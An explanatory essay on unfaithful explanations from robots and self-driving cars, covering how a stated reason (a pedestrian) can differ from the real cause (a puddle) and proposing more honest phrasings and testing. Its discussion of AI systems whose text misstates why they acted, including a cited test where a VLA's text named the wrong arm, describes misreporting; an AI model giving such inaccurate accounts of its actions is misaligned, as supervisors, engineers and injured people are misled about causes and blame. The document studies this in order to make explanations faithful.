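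A questionnaire given right after the first scene couldn't detect the harm done by an unfaithful explanation. Whichever robot people are watching, they have seen the same stop and heard the same sentence about the pedestrian, so on average their trust ratings will be the same. The harm appears only when just one of the two causes, real or stated, is present. Researchers would therefore have to use new scenes to test how well people predict the robot's actions and judge when to intervene, preferably paying them for getting these right. They could also count how many failures it takes before people stop believing the explanation.

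### How a false reason could do harm

Explanations already reach the public through cars on the road, and Kaufman and colleagues mention communication interfaces from Tesla and Waymo as examples. A display that shows a pedestrian the car has detected only has to be grounded, but one that presents the pedestrian as the reason for braking also has to be faithful.

People who supervise robots by reading their text may be misled about what the robots will do. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) reports that editing the internal numbers of G0.5, a VLA that can write a plan before moving, made its text name the other arm, but that arm still didn't move. The test was offline, with no physical robot, and the edits were artificial, but Wagner and colleagues' driving tests showed that mismatches between text and actions are common without any editing.

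The other harms are inferred by reasoning so far, because no one has good measurements of how often they happen. A false reason could make people intervene too late. Suppose a safety driver sees someone in the road and is about to brake when the car announces, "Slowing for the pedestrian." The driver waits to feel the car slow down. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels seven metres during half a second of waiting, so silence would have been safer.

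A false explanation could also lead engineers to repair the wrong part. If a robot keeps braking for puddles but its log lists pedestrians as the reason, an engineer may spend weeks collecting footage of pedestrians and retraining the system to recognise them. The retraining might even change the reason given in the log while the robot continues to brake for puddles. Without an explanation, the engineer would have had to compare the scenes where the robot braked, and might have noticed the water.

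Listeners can misplace blame in the same way. If a passenger falls when a bus brakes for a puddle, and the recording attributes the braking to a pedestrian, investigators may look for a careless pedestrian instead of a fault in the bus. The person at risk may even blame themselves. Someone who walks into a beam just after a guide robot announces a clear path could easily conclude that they had strayed from its lead, when the detector had missed the beam.

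### What a robot could honestly state

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a trustworthy explanation system should not present a made-up explanation when it lacks the information for a real one. The information a robot needs for a real explanation depends on how its words connect to its movement.

| Connection between words and movement | Honest statement |
|---|---|
| The system scores named skills and picks one | "I'm looking for a sponge. That scored higher than picking one up." |
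| A fixed rule triggers the brakes | "I stopped because the collision rule triggered." |
| Tests show that a stated decision controls the path | "I slowed down because the system chose 'slow down'. I can't confirm why it chose that." |
| A narrator describes a separate planner's route | "The route turns right here. There is a chair on the left." |
| The model writes reasons that nobody has tested | "I braked. My text mentioned a pedestrian, but I can't confirm that this was the cause." |

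A sentence can imply a reason without using the word "because". Kaufman and colleagues treated the second half of "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" as the reason for braking, and passengers presumably did too. The narrator's two sentences in the table imply reasons in the same way. A robot could avoid this by announcing movements and hazards separately, and giving reasons only when someone asks.

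That would also suit people who need short instructions, such as a blind person approaching a turn, who has little use for a discussion of causation. The guide-dog participants valued a definite tone. The robot can be definite about what it is going to do, provided the announcement comes from the plan it will carry out. It should be more careful about what it has seen. If its detector can't recognise beams, "No chairs or people detected" is still short and true, whereas "path clear" may be false.

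There is some evidence that hearing about a robot's confidence or sensor findings affects what people do. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people worked with a simulated or remote partner robot that inspected buildings and reported whether they were safe. In some versions the robot also said how confident it was, and in others it said what its sensors had or hadn't found. The type of explanation affected people's trust, how often they followed the robot's advice, and how many of their decisions were correct. One version of the robot had a faulty camera and couldn't detect threats that had to be seen. A human partner could notice a gap like that from a list of sensor readings, but not from "I think the place is safe." *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when cars should talk, cites evidence that communicating uncertainty helps people judge what a system can do.

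A supervisor with more time could receive both sides, as in Palod and colleagues' most successful format. If a car's text calls for a stop but its planned path continues, the display could show both instead of a single fluent sentence that hides the conflict.

Makers could also publish how often a type of explanation passes a test in which engineers remove the stated cause. Suppose engineers take 200 recorded stops that a car attributed to pedestrians, erase the pedestrian from each recording, and find that the car no longer brakes in 170. A passenger who asked about a stop could then hear, "In tests, the pedestrian made the difference in 170 of 200 stops like this one." That wouldn't settle why the car stopped this time, but it would give the passenger a reason to believe the explanation other than how convincing it sounds.
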